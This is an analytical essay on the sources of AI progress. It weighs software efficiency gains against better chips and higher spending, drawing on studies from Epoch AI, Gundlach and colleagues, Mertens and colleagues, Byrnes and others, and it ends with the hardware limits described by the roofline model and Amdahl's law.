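The results from SAT and chess agree fairly well with an older survey by Katja Grace, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which covers SAT, chess, Go, factoring large numbers, mixed-integer programming and machine learning. According to a summary by AI Impacts, *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Chess programs had improved by around 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and hardware explained about half of this, though the estimates were noisy. Hardware also explained around half of the improvement in Go.

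AI Impacts has low confidence in the overall figure, and the underlying data end in 2013. The figure may also overstate typical progress, because some areas, including mixed-integer programming, came to attention through their software improvements. This kind of selection can have a large effect. SAT solvers improved by 5% to 15% a year in competitions, but retrospective studies, which chose their problems afterwards, found much faster progress.

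Other methods can give hardware a larger share. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes 49% to 94% of the improvement in fields such as chess, Go and weather prediction to computing power. These figures are statistical shares of past improvement and don't measure how well modern software would run on old machines. There is also little reason to expect a constant split, since even in the SAT experiment software's contribution was nearly three times larger on the new computer than on the old one.

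### Later methods on a small neural network

In *Deep Neural Nets* (2022), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy re-created one of the first practical neural networks, which Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postal codes. The original network had about 10,000 parameters and took three days to train on a workstation. Karpathy's version trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster. The original images were lost, so he used similar ones from a later collection. His version misread 82 of 2,007 test images, compared with 102 in the original paper.

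Karpathy then added later methods one at a time, without enlarging the network:

| Change | Passes through the data | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| Re-creation of the 1989 method | 23 | 82 |
| Modern loss function for classification | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW, a newer optimiser | 23 | 72 |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout (randomly switching off units) and a simpler activation function | 80 | 32 |

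The later methods removed about 60% of the errors, but training took almost four times as long, equivalent to nearly 12 days on the 1989 workstation. Longer training alone would not have produced this improvement, since the original method hardly improved with more passes over the data. About seven times more data reduced the original method's errors from 82 to 54. Combining the extra data with the later methods reduced them to 24, close to the 21 that would have remained if the two reductions had multiplied.

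The overhang was also limited. Karpathy soon ran out of changes that helped, and a tiny transformer did worse than the old type of network. Many later inventions, such as the shortcut connections that help very deep networks learn, become useful only in much larger models. Karpathy concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

For language models, the closest comparison is between gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3. Epoch AI's estimate of algorithmic progress, 2 to 5 times a year, would compound to roughly 30 to 3,000 times over the five years between them. But the comparison holds the number of operations fixed, not the hardware, so it doesn't show whether GPT-3's chips could have run the newer model's training efficiently.

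The two models also differ in their training after pretraining. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*, the newer model went through supervised fine-tuning and a reinforcement learning stage that used a lot of compute, and it learned to reason before answering. Part of its advantage may therefore come from using extra compute when answering. If OpenAI also used larger models to produce training data, the comparison omits the compute for those models.

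### Could anyone have found these methods earlier?

The chess, digit and SAT results show that old machines could have done more with better methods, but not that researchers could have found those methods without later machines. Karpathy's five training runs would have taken about four weeks on the 1989 workstation, but under 15 minutes on his laptop. Three decades of other people's experiments had also shown him which ideas were likely to work.

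Some of the improvements look achievable on the old hardware. Shifting the training images by a pixel reduced errors more than any other single change, and required an idea and about eight days on the old workstation. Other improvements depend more directly on later computers. Christiano pointed out that some of the knowledge in modern chess programs came from having computers play or analyse enormous numbers of games. He wanted to exclude any such knowledge that would have taken too much compute to obtain in the old program's time.

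Some algorithmic gains in large language models may have depended on growth in compute. Epoch AI suggests that training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, even if someone had thought of it, and that developers needed larger models to find out whether the method worked. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* reports a 170-fold fall in the compute needed for a model at GPT-3's level, but warns against treating such figures as causal contributions. The efficiency gain might not have happened without the growth in compute.

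### Are chess and SAT a fair guide to neural networks?

Chess and SAT programs use most of their compute while solving a problem, whereas a neural network can use an enormous amount beforehand, in training. If an experiment tests old and new software on old and new hardware but counts only the compute used to solve problems, gains from hardware can therefore look like gains from software. One commenter on Christiano's proposal gave the example of the Go program KataGo. It plays at a level on a single processor core, with very little lookahead, that older programs could not reach on large clusters. The commenter argued that KataGo's search methods were old and that its strength came mainly from a neural network that only modern hardware made practical to train.

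Another commenter objected that chess is unusual. They argued that people can study its progress over decades because it improved slowly and steadily, while in other fields a single discovery has made an impossible task easy. Christiano accepted that specific improvements differ, but thought the returns to research in several fields still provide some evidence about neural networks.

The chess evidence shows that software progress can be large, but it gives little support for applying the half-and-half split between hardware and software to language models. Neural networks also seem less suited to old machines. hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 points on 1990s hardware. A large enough network would not fit in an old machine's memory, so it could not run at all.

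## How much progress is due to software, to better chips and to more spending?

For language models, researchers can also estimate the split from records of developers' compute use, chips and spending. Based on these records, training compute appears to have grown mainly because developers spent more. Chips improved far more slowly than training compute grew, and probably more slowly than software improved.

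### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times, according to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown about 10,000-fold over the whole period.

To find out where the growth came from, Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the chips and the training times of the largest models since 2018:

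| Factor | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 40% |
| Length of the training run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |

The product of the three factors grew 3.6 times a year, a little less than the 4.2 times that Epoch AI measured for compute itself, because some models lack records for one factor and others for another. Among models with complete records, the product grew 4.3 times a year. Utilisation also seems to have risen, by about 1.1 times a year, which would account for about 7% of the growth, but only 22 models had usable figures.

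Faster chips therefore supplied roughly a quarter of the increase. The rest came from using more chips for longer, and both cost money.

Lengthening training runs can't contribute to progress for much longer. A developer who wants the best model by a certain date can start early and perform more operations, or wait for better chips and methods. If the run lasts T years, and chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the effective compute by the deadline is proportional to T·e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that each year software becomes 3 times as efficient and chips deliver 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If frontier runs keep lengthening at the recent rate of 1.4 times a year, they would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August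 2025 to September 2029.

If software improved tenfold each year instead, the best length for a training run would be 4.6 months. The formula assumes that a developer cannot adopt new chips or methods partway through a run. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same pace.

### How fast chips improve

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) analysed 102 Nvidia chips released between 2007 and 2025. Peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI, grew by 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years. Launch prices rose by 15% a year, so speed per dollar grew by 41% a year. For the fastest chip of each year, speed per watt grew by 55%.

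Most other estimates are lower. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* finds a similar growth in speed, about 1.6 times a year since 2015, but finds that performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, or grows 32% a year. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* finds that the energy efficiency of leading chips doubles about every two years. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that other studies give too much weight to rarely used devices. They also object to separate trends for ordinary circuits and tensor cores, the specialised circuits for matrix multiplication that Nvidia introduced in 2017.

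Hardware support for 16-bit numbers and then tensor cores together raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. A growth rate fitted across such a jump may not continue. Halving the number of bits used for each number also roughly doubles a chip's speed, but Epoch AI thinks there is little or no room to go below the 8 or 4 bits now common.

Performance per dollar also improves in bursts. Epoch AI calculated it for all the AI chips sold in each quarter, multiplying operations per second by the number of bits so that switching to shorter numbers wouldn't by itself count as progress. It grew by an average of 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. But it grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers were still mostly getting H100s, and then began roughly doubling each year as they switched to the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. An estimate of hardware progress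 over one or two years may therefore mostly reflect where those years fall in the cycle of chip generations.

These are all peak figures, which overstate the gain for programs limited by memory, because memory bandwidth grew by only 23% a year in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data. Peak figures can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for compute capacity. The agent measure also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

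### Spending and software on the same scale

Performance per dollar is the better measure for separating hardware progress from spending, because faster chips also cost more. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a frontier model grows 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the 1.49-fold annual gain in performance per dollar gives 5.2-fold annual growth in compute, close to the measured rate. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about 76% of the growth and better chips for 24%.

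Chip sales also suggest that higher spending contributed more than better chips. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold after inflation, from about $4 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion in late 2025. Performance per dollar rose only 2.5-fold, so spending again accounts for three quarters of the growth in computing power. At OpenAI, data-centre power tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while computing power grew about fourfold each year, according to Epoch AI. More efficient hardware supplied only about a fifth of that growth.

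The table compares these trends with two estimates of software progress. Epoch AI used the lower estimate to calculate the best length for a training run. The higher one is Anson Ho's best guess, which includes post-training.

| Trend | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute | 5× | 5 months |
| Cost of a frontier training run | 3.5× | 7 months |
| Speed of a chip | 1.6× | 18 months |
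| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 21 months |
| Chip performance per watt | 1.4× | 25 months |
| Software efficiency, lower estimate | 3× | 8 months |
| Software efficiency, higher estimate | 10× | 4 months |

With the lower software estimate, spending accounts for about 46% of the growth in effective compute, software for 40% and better chips for 14%. With the higher estimate, software accounts for 58%, spending for 32% and better chips for 10%. Better chips contribute least in both cases, and would still contribute least if software improved only twofold each year.

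### The "Secret Sauce" study

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson divided software progress further, into methods that all developers share and methods that give one developer an advantage. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most came from a public leaderboard of open-weight models, and many were variants of the same base models. They excluded reasoning models because the amount of compute those models use when answering was unknown.

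The measure of performance, y, was the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, adjusted for lucky guesses. Training compute, C, was six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The regression was

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The period term measures progress shared by all developers, the developer term measures a company's lasting advantage, and the model term is whatever remains. The estimate of β was 0.79, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by 2.2. A model that scored 30% would then score about 49%. Dividing any other term by β converts it into a compute-equivalent gain:

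gain = 10^(term/β)

The term for shared progress was 0.692 in the last period relative to the first, which implies that matching the scores of late 2024 would have required 7.5 times as much compute in early 2023. This is a gain of about 3.5 times a year, measured between the midpoints of the two periods. The whole gain had appeared by the middle period, which ended in June 2024, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that progress then stopped.

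Developers differed by more than this. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, while Microsoft and Nvidia used it about 61 times as efficiently. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are roughly 9 to 13 times, but none is statistically distinguishable from no advantage, so the study is least informative about the companies whose methods are of most interest.

Compute efficiency also varied widely among models from the same developer. After accounting for release period, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in performance, developers 14% and shared progress 7%. The remaining 47% was specific to individual models.

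The researchers then used the regression to explain two kinds of improvement. One was the rise in the best score, from 30.2% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for GPT-4.5. The other was that major developers could score at least 15% with smaller models. Google's Flan-UL2 was the first to pass that mark, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did so with a fiftieth of the compute. When small developers are included, the compute needed fell about 8,000-fold. The table shows the contributions in log-odds, rounded.

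| Source of change | Best model | Smallest model scoring 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model-specific factors | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, which alone would have raised the score by more than the actual increase. On a separate test of hard mathematics, the shared gain was larger (11-fold), but compute was still the main source of frontier performance.

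### Why software looks small at the frontier and large below it

Shared progress contributed 0.7 in both comparisons. It looks small at the frontier because compute grew so much there, and large below the frontier because compute fell while the score stayed about the same. A developer can use the 7.5-fold gain to build either a better model or a cheaper one.

But the equality is partly built into the regression, because the formula gives all models in a period one shared gain. When Mertens and colleagues let the effect of compute change between periods, it rose by up to a quarter, as it would if newer methods worked better at large scale. The increase was not statistically significant.

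The 8,000-fold figure also reflects selection. It compares the most efficient model at each date, chosen from hundreds. Because efficiency varies so much between models, the one chosen is likely to be unusual, and its score may reflect specialised training or luck as well as better general methods. Mertens and colleagues also count distillation as part of a developer's "secret sauce", although their formula omits the compute of the larger model being distilled.

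### How reliable are the shares?

Here too, the order in which we credit the causes matters if we express the result as a score. If Llama 2 70B gets the extra compute first and then the shared progress, its score rises from 30% to 89% and then to 94%, so shared progress adds 5 percentage points. If shared progress comes first, it adds 16 points, from 30% to 47%. Log-odds avoid this problem, but only because the regression assumes that the contributions add up on that scale, which is not true of scale-dependent innovations. The same problem affects the shares that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated.

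The choice of sample matters even more. Among the 61 models from major developers with above-median compute, β is 0.47. With that value, the 5,000-fold increase contributes 1.7 to the log-odds instead of 2.9, and the shared gain becomes about 50-fold instead of 7.5-fold. For all 122 models from major developers, the shared gain is about 2.2-fold and not statistically significant. Estimates based on the Llama models are just as sensitive to the assumed benefit of compute.

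The 5,000-fold figure is doubtful. Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 appeared about 1.6 years apart, and at fivefold yearly growth, frontier compute would have risen only about 13-fold. Part of the discrepancy arises because Llama 2 70B was not among the largest models of its day, which already included GPT-4. The figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is an outside estimate from LifeArchitect.ai. It is eight times the compute of Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, more than half of its apparent inefficiency (the −1.3 in the table) would be due to an error in the compute estimate. Anthropic disclosed its training compute in late 2026, but most leading developers keep theirs secret.

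Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates for proprietary models. The best model at the end of the period was then DeepSeek-V3, which used about 80 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. This increase still accounts for roughly four fifths of the rise in log-odds, so the conclusion that scale mattered most at the frontier still holds, although the increase in compute is far smaller.

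Most such accounts also count only the compute used in the final training run. They leave out the compute used in the experiments that lead to new methods, and the pay of the researchers who run them. Epoch AI estimated that research and development staff made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. If a laboratory doubles its experiments and finds a better method, the accounts attribute the gain to software, even though the laboratory spent more to find it. They therefore understate how much spending contributed.

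The study's results may also describe current progress poorly because its main data left out reasoning models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from extra compute at answer time. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its combined benchmark index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. Reasoning models need extra compute to train and to run, so the difference is not purely a software gain. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models to their data, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though it remained the largest factor.

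## Where do the measured efficiency gains come from?

Estimates of software progress usually combine everything that makes training more efficient into one number. A severalfold yearly gain could come from a steady supply of small inventions, from a few large ones that help more as training runs grow, or from better data. Experiments suggest that small inventions contribute little. Much of the measured fall in pretraining loss may come from scaling up the transformer, and much of the rise in benchmark scores may come from better data.

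### Small inventions add up to little

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

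| Modern choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising values before each layer | Normalising them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser | SGD, a simpler optimiser | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Under 1.05× |

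These gains overlap. When the researchers reverted the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule together, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, less than the 3.55-fold loss expected from the separate results. They compare reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in a Model T. Testing components one at a time can therefore exaggerate what each contributed.

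Replacing the transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network) made a larger difference. An LSTM, the standard design for language models before the transformer, reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. Including published estimates for better datasets, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their parts for each token, brought the total gain to a factor of about 76. The gain to be explained is some 290 times larger.

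### Why the transformer's advantage grows

The missing gain might appear only at larger scales. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design so that settings chosen for transformers would not handicap the LSTMs.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a loss of 5.3, but 29 times as much to reach 4.4. By contrast, the curves for the modern transformer and an early one, without the four later changes, were almost parallel. Changing the optimiser also made little difference to the slope.

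The fitted scaling laws show why the gap widens:

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7·C^(−0.067)

Modern transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2·C^(−0.093)

Suppose the transformer uses compute C. The LSTM matches its loss when its own compute, G·C, satisfies

39.7·(G·C)^(−0.067) = 86.2·C^(−0.093)

Solving for the compute-equivalent gain gives

G = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.067) · C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ 9.4 × 10^(−6) · C^0.39

Because the transformer's exponent is larger, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4, with no change to either design.

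| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Loss | Compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 4.70 | 15× |
| 10^17 | 4.16 | 37× |
| 10^19 | 3.37 | 220× |
| 10^22 | 2.68 | 3,200× |

Only the first row is close to the experiments, and the others extrapolate from the fitted curves. The published exponents are rounded, so the formula gives gaps of about 7 and 25, while the paper reports 7.9 and 29.

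The choice of reference model can determine whether there appears to be any progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with increasing compute. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they remain twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout, so growth by that measure is zero.

### Dividing compute between model size and data

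A second change, in how developers divide compute between model size and training data, also became more valuable with scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute (C) on a larger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and tokens should grow about equally, and demonstrated this with their Chinchilla model. Later work traced the earlier advice to very small test models, uncounted parameters and a poorly chosen warm-up period at the start of training.

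The two recipes give similar results around 10^20 FLOP, but the older one moves further from the best balance as compute grows. According to a formula derived by Gundlach and colleagues, switching to the newer recipe improves efficiency by a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. These figures assume that developers followed the older recipe, which is unclear for many models.

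The researchers then combined all the changes at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their estimate of a notable model's compute in 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer, with the 2020 recipe | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and small changes since 2017 | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

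The first version of the paper gave a total efficiency gain of 6,930 times. The revised total works out to 2.1 times a year, while the estimate it was meant to explain is 2.8 times a year. This leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

On this account, part of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress appears only when compute grows, through either better chips or higher spending. Small models would therefore have improved much less. For a model trained with 10^16 FLOP, the total gain from algorithms could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, makes a similar comparison with the first version's figures. It puts the gain by 2025 at 21,400-fold if compute grows as it did historically and 155-fold if compute stays at 10^18 FLOP.

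### How far can the curves be extended?

The largest LSTMs used about 10^17 FLOP, so the total depends on extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Over that distance, small errors in the slopes cause very large errors in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the loss measured at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and the Chinchilla recipe still accounted for most of the total.

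The study treats the difference between the fitted exponents for the early transformer (0.089) and the modern one (0.093) as negligible, but it matters at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. At that scale, the fitted curves give the early transformer a gain of about 1,400-fold over the LSTM and the modern one a gain of about 3,600-fold.

The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage. The researchers used one layer because two did worse, but few people have studied how best to scale up LSTMs. Better settings could narrow the gap, as they did in later comparisons between the SGD and Adam optimisers. The study covers only pretraining up to 2023, so it excludes reinforcement learning and other post-training, and it didn't test different datasets.

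Some of the gains it treats as constant may also grow. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models increases with compute, with estimates of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20. These estimates are inconsistent with each other and with the factor of 2 in the table, so how much this method contributes is very uncertain.

Some evidence from larger models suggests that small experiments can miss real differences. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) used 64 training runs to compare transformers with linear models, whose compute grows more slowly with text length. The models had 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and were trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Several differences between designs were clear in benchmark scores but almost invisible in runs with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. This supports the general idea of scale dependence but does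 not test the gap between LSTMs and transformers.

Scale dependence also may not explain the original estimate. One commenter on a post by Steven Byrnes, discussed below, pointed out that the data behind the 22,000-fold figure include many models from after 2018, with different dates and amounts of compute. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the statistical fit should in principle have found no progress in those years. But the commenter added that the results are very noisy. Observational studies of newer models can't yet settle this either, because Ho, Denain and colleagues had too little data to test for scale dependence and assumed there was none.

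### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

Jack Sanderson and colleagues had suggested earlier, in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, that the largest advances depend on scale. They sort advances into two classes, and an advance counts as compute-dependent only if it brings little benefit, or does harm, at low compute. Gundlach and colleagues instead treat the gain as a continuous function of compute. In their experiments the transformer was already several times as efficient as the LSTM at the smallest scale, so its gain fits Gundlach's idea of scale dependence better than Sanderson's.

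Sanderson and colleagues estimated the transformer's efficiency gain from the translation results in the 2017 paper that introduced it. The basic transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, while the best earlier system for English to French had used 7.7 × 10^19, a gain of at least 20-fold. A larger transformer used 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to match a group of convolutional networks that had used 1.2 × 10^21, a gain of about 50-fold. By comparison, the compute-independent methods in Sanderson and colleagues' own experiments gave a combined gain of 3.5-fold.

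Those experiments provide little support for the distinction. As a commenter on Epoch AI's summary of the work noted, the experiments included only one compute-dependent method, multi-query attention. That method is meant to save memory when a model runs, so its failure to reduce training loss shows little about whether its benefits grow with scale.

The commenter also disputed the summary's conclusion that developers need a lot of compute to discover the largest advances. The transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention all first appeared in experiments of about 10^19 FLOP or less, which is roughly an hour on one H100 and ten million times less than a frontier training run. A method's gain can grow with scale and still be visible in small experiments, especially if researchers measure and extrapolate the trend. But the trend is not always reliable. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain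 GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale.

### The case for better data

Gundlach and colleagues kept the training data the same, so their experiments could not show how much improvements in data contributed. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data account for most of what people call algorithmic progress in recent years. The main example is that Qwen3 performs far better than Llama 2 despite having almost the same architecture and training set-up. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering data aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. Developers also pay experts to write examples, and two of the main suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

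Millidge offered this as a judgement from experience and proposed testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combining published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and using up to 10^19 FLOP per model. They measured performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss is hard to compare between models trained on different text. Better data gave a gain of 12.0 and better model recipes a gain of 3.7.

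Multiplying the separate gains from data and model would give a combined gain of 44 times. But the measured gain from changing both was 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over the six years, so the contributions overlap a great deal. If both separate gains were measured from the 2019 combination, data account for 92% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale when the data change first, and 52% when the model changes first. Data contribute more than the model in either order, but the difference may be much smaller than the separate figures suggest.

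Patel and Han expect the balance to differ for larger models. Careful filtering helps small models because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. A large model needs so much text that strict filtering would force it to train on the same passages many times, which can do more harm than including some poor material. Many inventions in model design also make large training runs possible by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, but small experiments show almost none of this benefit.

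In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), Gundlach is more sceptical about data. The paper discusses Andrej Karpathy's re-creations of GPT-2, which matched the original models' scores on one benchmark with about 3 to 10 times fewer tokens. The re-creations used a carefully filtered dataset, but they also avoided GPT-2's many repeated passes over the same text and balanced model size and data better. Gundlach suspects that higher data quality alone gave only a 2- to 4-fold gain over the period, though data may matter more for specialised tests such as advanced mathematics.

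In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho considers both explanations important. Ho points out that if efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which seems to be more than the differences in their architecture can explain. Synthetic data and distillation could explain some of the rest. Better data would also explain why capabilities kept improving during a year in which training compute grew little. However, Ho is not convinced that either explanation is sufficient, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

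The two explanations are partly about different measurements. Training on better data does little to improve a model's predictions of a fixed set of ordinary text, such as the Wikipedia articles behind the 22,000-fold estimate, but it can greatly improve the model's scores on questions that resemble the data. Progress from better data therefore tends to show up in studies of benchmark scores but not in studies of loss.

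### Byrnes's breakdown

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the term "algorithmic progress" mixes together several things that do not grow in the same way:

| Source of improvement | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | Architecture, optimiser, mixture of experts | Under 10× since 2018, apart from the transformer and its correct scaling |
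| Longer context | Attention methods that need less memory | Probably very important, but not quantified |
| Adaptation to hardware | Faster code, less precise arithmetic | Perhaps 20× over a careless first version, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, distillation | Important for benchmarks, but not quantified |
| New kinds of training and use | Reinforcement learning, images, tools | Not naturally measured as efficiency |

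Byrnes compares three estimates that seem to agree. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found a 2.8-fold gain per year, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives about threefold, but for the cost of running models instead of training them. It found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, then reached the lower figure by using only open models, to limit the effect of competition, and dividing by the fall in hardware prices.

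Byrnes thinks these figures have different causes. The first mostly reflects the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM. The second may include some double counting. For instance, a company might buy more chips, see utilisation fall from 60% to 40% because of slow connections between them, and then restore it to 60% with better code. If it records the recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts the new chips at 60% utilisation, it counts the same improvement twice. The third figure mostly reflects distillation from ever better large models.

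One commenter objected that distillation should bring only a one-time gain, since small models then improve at the same rate as the large ones they copy. Byrnes replied that improvement at that rate is enough to keep lowering costs. If a developer can distil an older model into 100 billion parameters and a newer one into 40 billion with the same benchmark scores, the price of that performance falls even though the distillation method hasn't changed. The commenter largely accepted this.

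Byrnes also checked the breakdown against nanochat, a small model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it cost about $73, roughly 600 times less than the $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for adaptation to hardware and 8 for better data. But Byrnes guessed these factors to match the total, so they show only that the breakdown is possible. Byrnes has no experience of training language models and asked readers for corrections.

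Several readers thought the estimate for learning algorithms was too low. One listed more than a dozen methods that DeepSeek and Kimi models use but Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including an optimiser called Muon that might give a twofold gain on its own. A reply on behalf of the study noted that it covers only methods from 2012 to mid-2023. After the discussion, Byrnes raised the estimate from 3–5 to 10.

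Another commenter questioned the boundary between data and algorithms. Reinforcement learning lets a smaller model match a larger one trained without it, so its effect can be expressed as an efficiency gain. But the method and the tasks used for this training are of little use without each other. Synthetic data raise a similar problem, because producing them often requires a better algorithm.

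## How much faster can software make the same chip?

Byrnes estimates that adapting programs to hardware speeds them up by a factor of perhaps 20 and notes that this gain is limited. No program can run faster than the chip's peak speed. Most run well below it because the chip often has to wait for data and some steps cannot run in parallel.

### Why programs fall short of the peak

The roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson introduced in 2009, shows how memory limits speed:

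attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

*FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) lists the H100's peak for 16-bit matrix multiplication as 989 trillion operations a second and its main memory bandwidth as 3.35 trillion bytes a second. To reach the peak, a program must perform at least 989/3.35 ≈ 295 operations for each byte it moves to or from main memory.

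Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ operations. At two bytes per number, reading both matrices and writing the result moves 6n² bytes, so the program performs n/3 operations per byte. With n = 256 that is 85 operations per byte, and memory bandwidth limits the chip to 286 trillion operations a second, or 29% of its peak. Memory stops being the limit once n reaches about 900. Memory limits matrix addition far more, because addition performs only one operation for every six bytes at any size.

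Amdahl's law covers steps that cannot run in parallel. If a change makes a share p of the running time s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A program that can divide 95% of its work among 18 processor cores runs 1/(0.05 + 0.95/18) = 9.7 times faster on them than on one core. No number of cores could make it more than 20 times faster.

Chips that train a model together can lose little speed waiting for one another. Nvidia says that its training software keeps about 97% to 98.5% of the ideal speed at 1,024 chips, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records*. *The Million Dollar Matrix Multiply* lists many causes of smaller losses, including awkward matrix sizes, how data are aligned in memory, power limits that slow the chip, and the values in the matrices.

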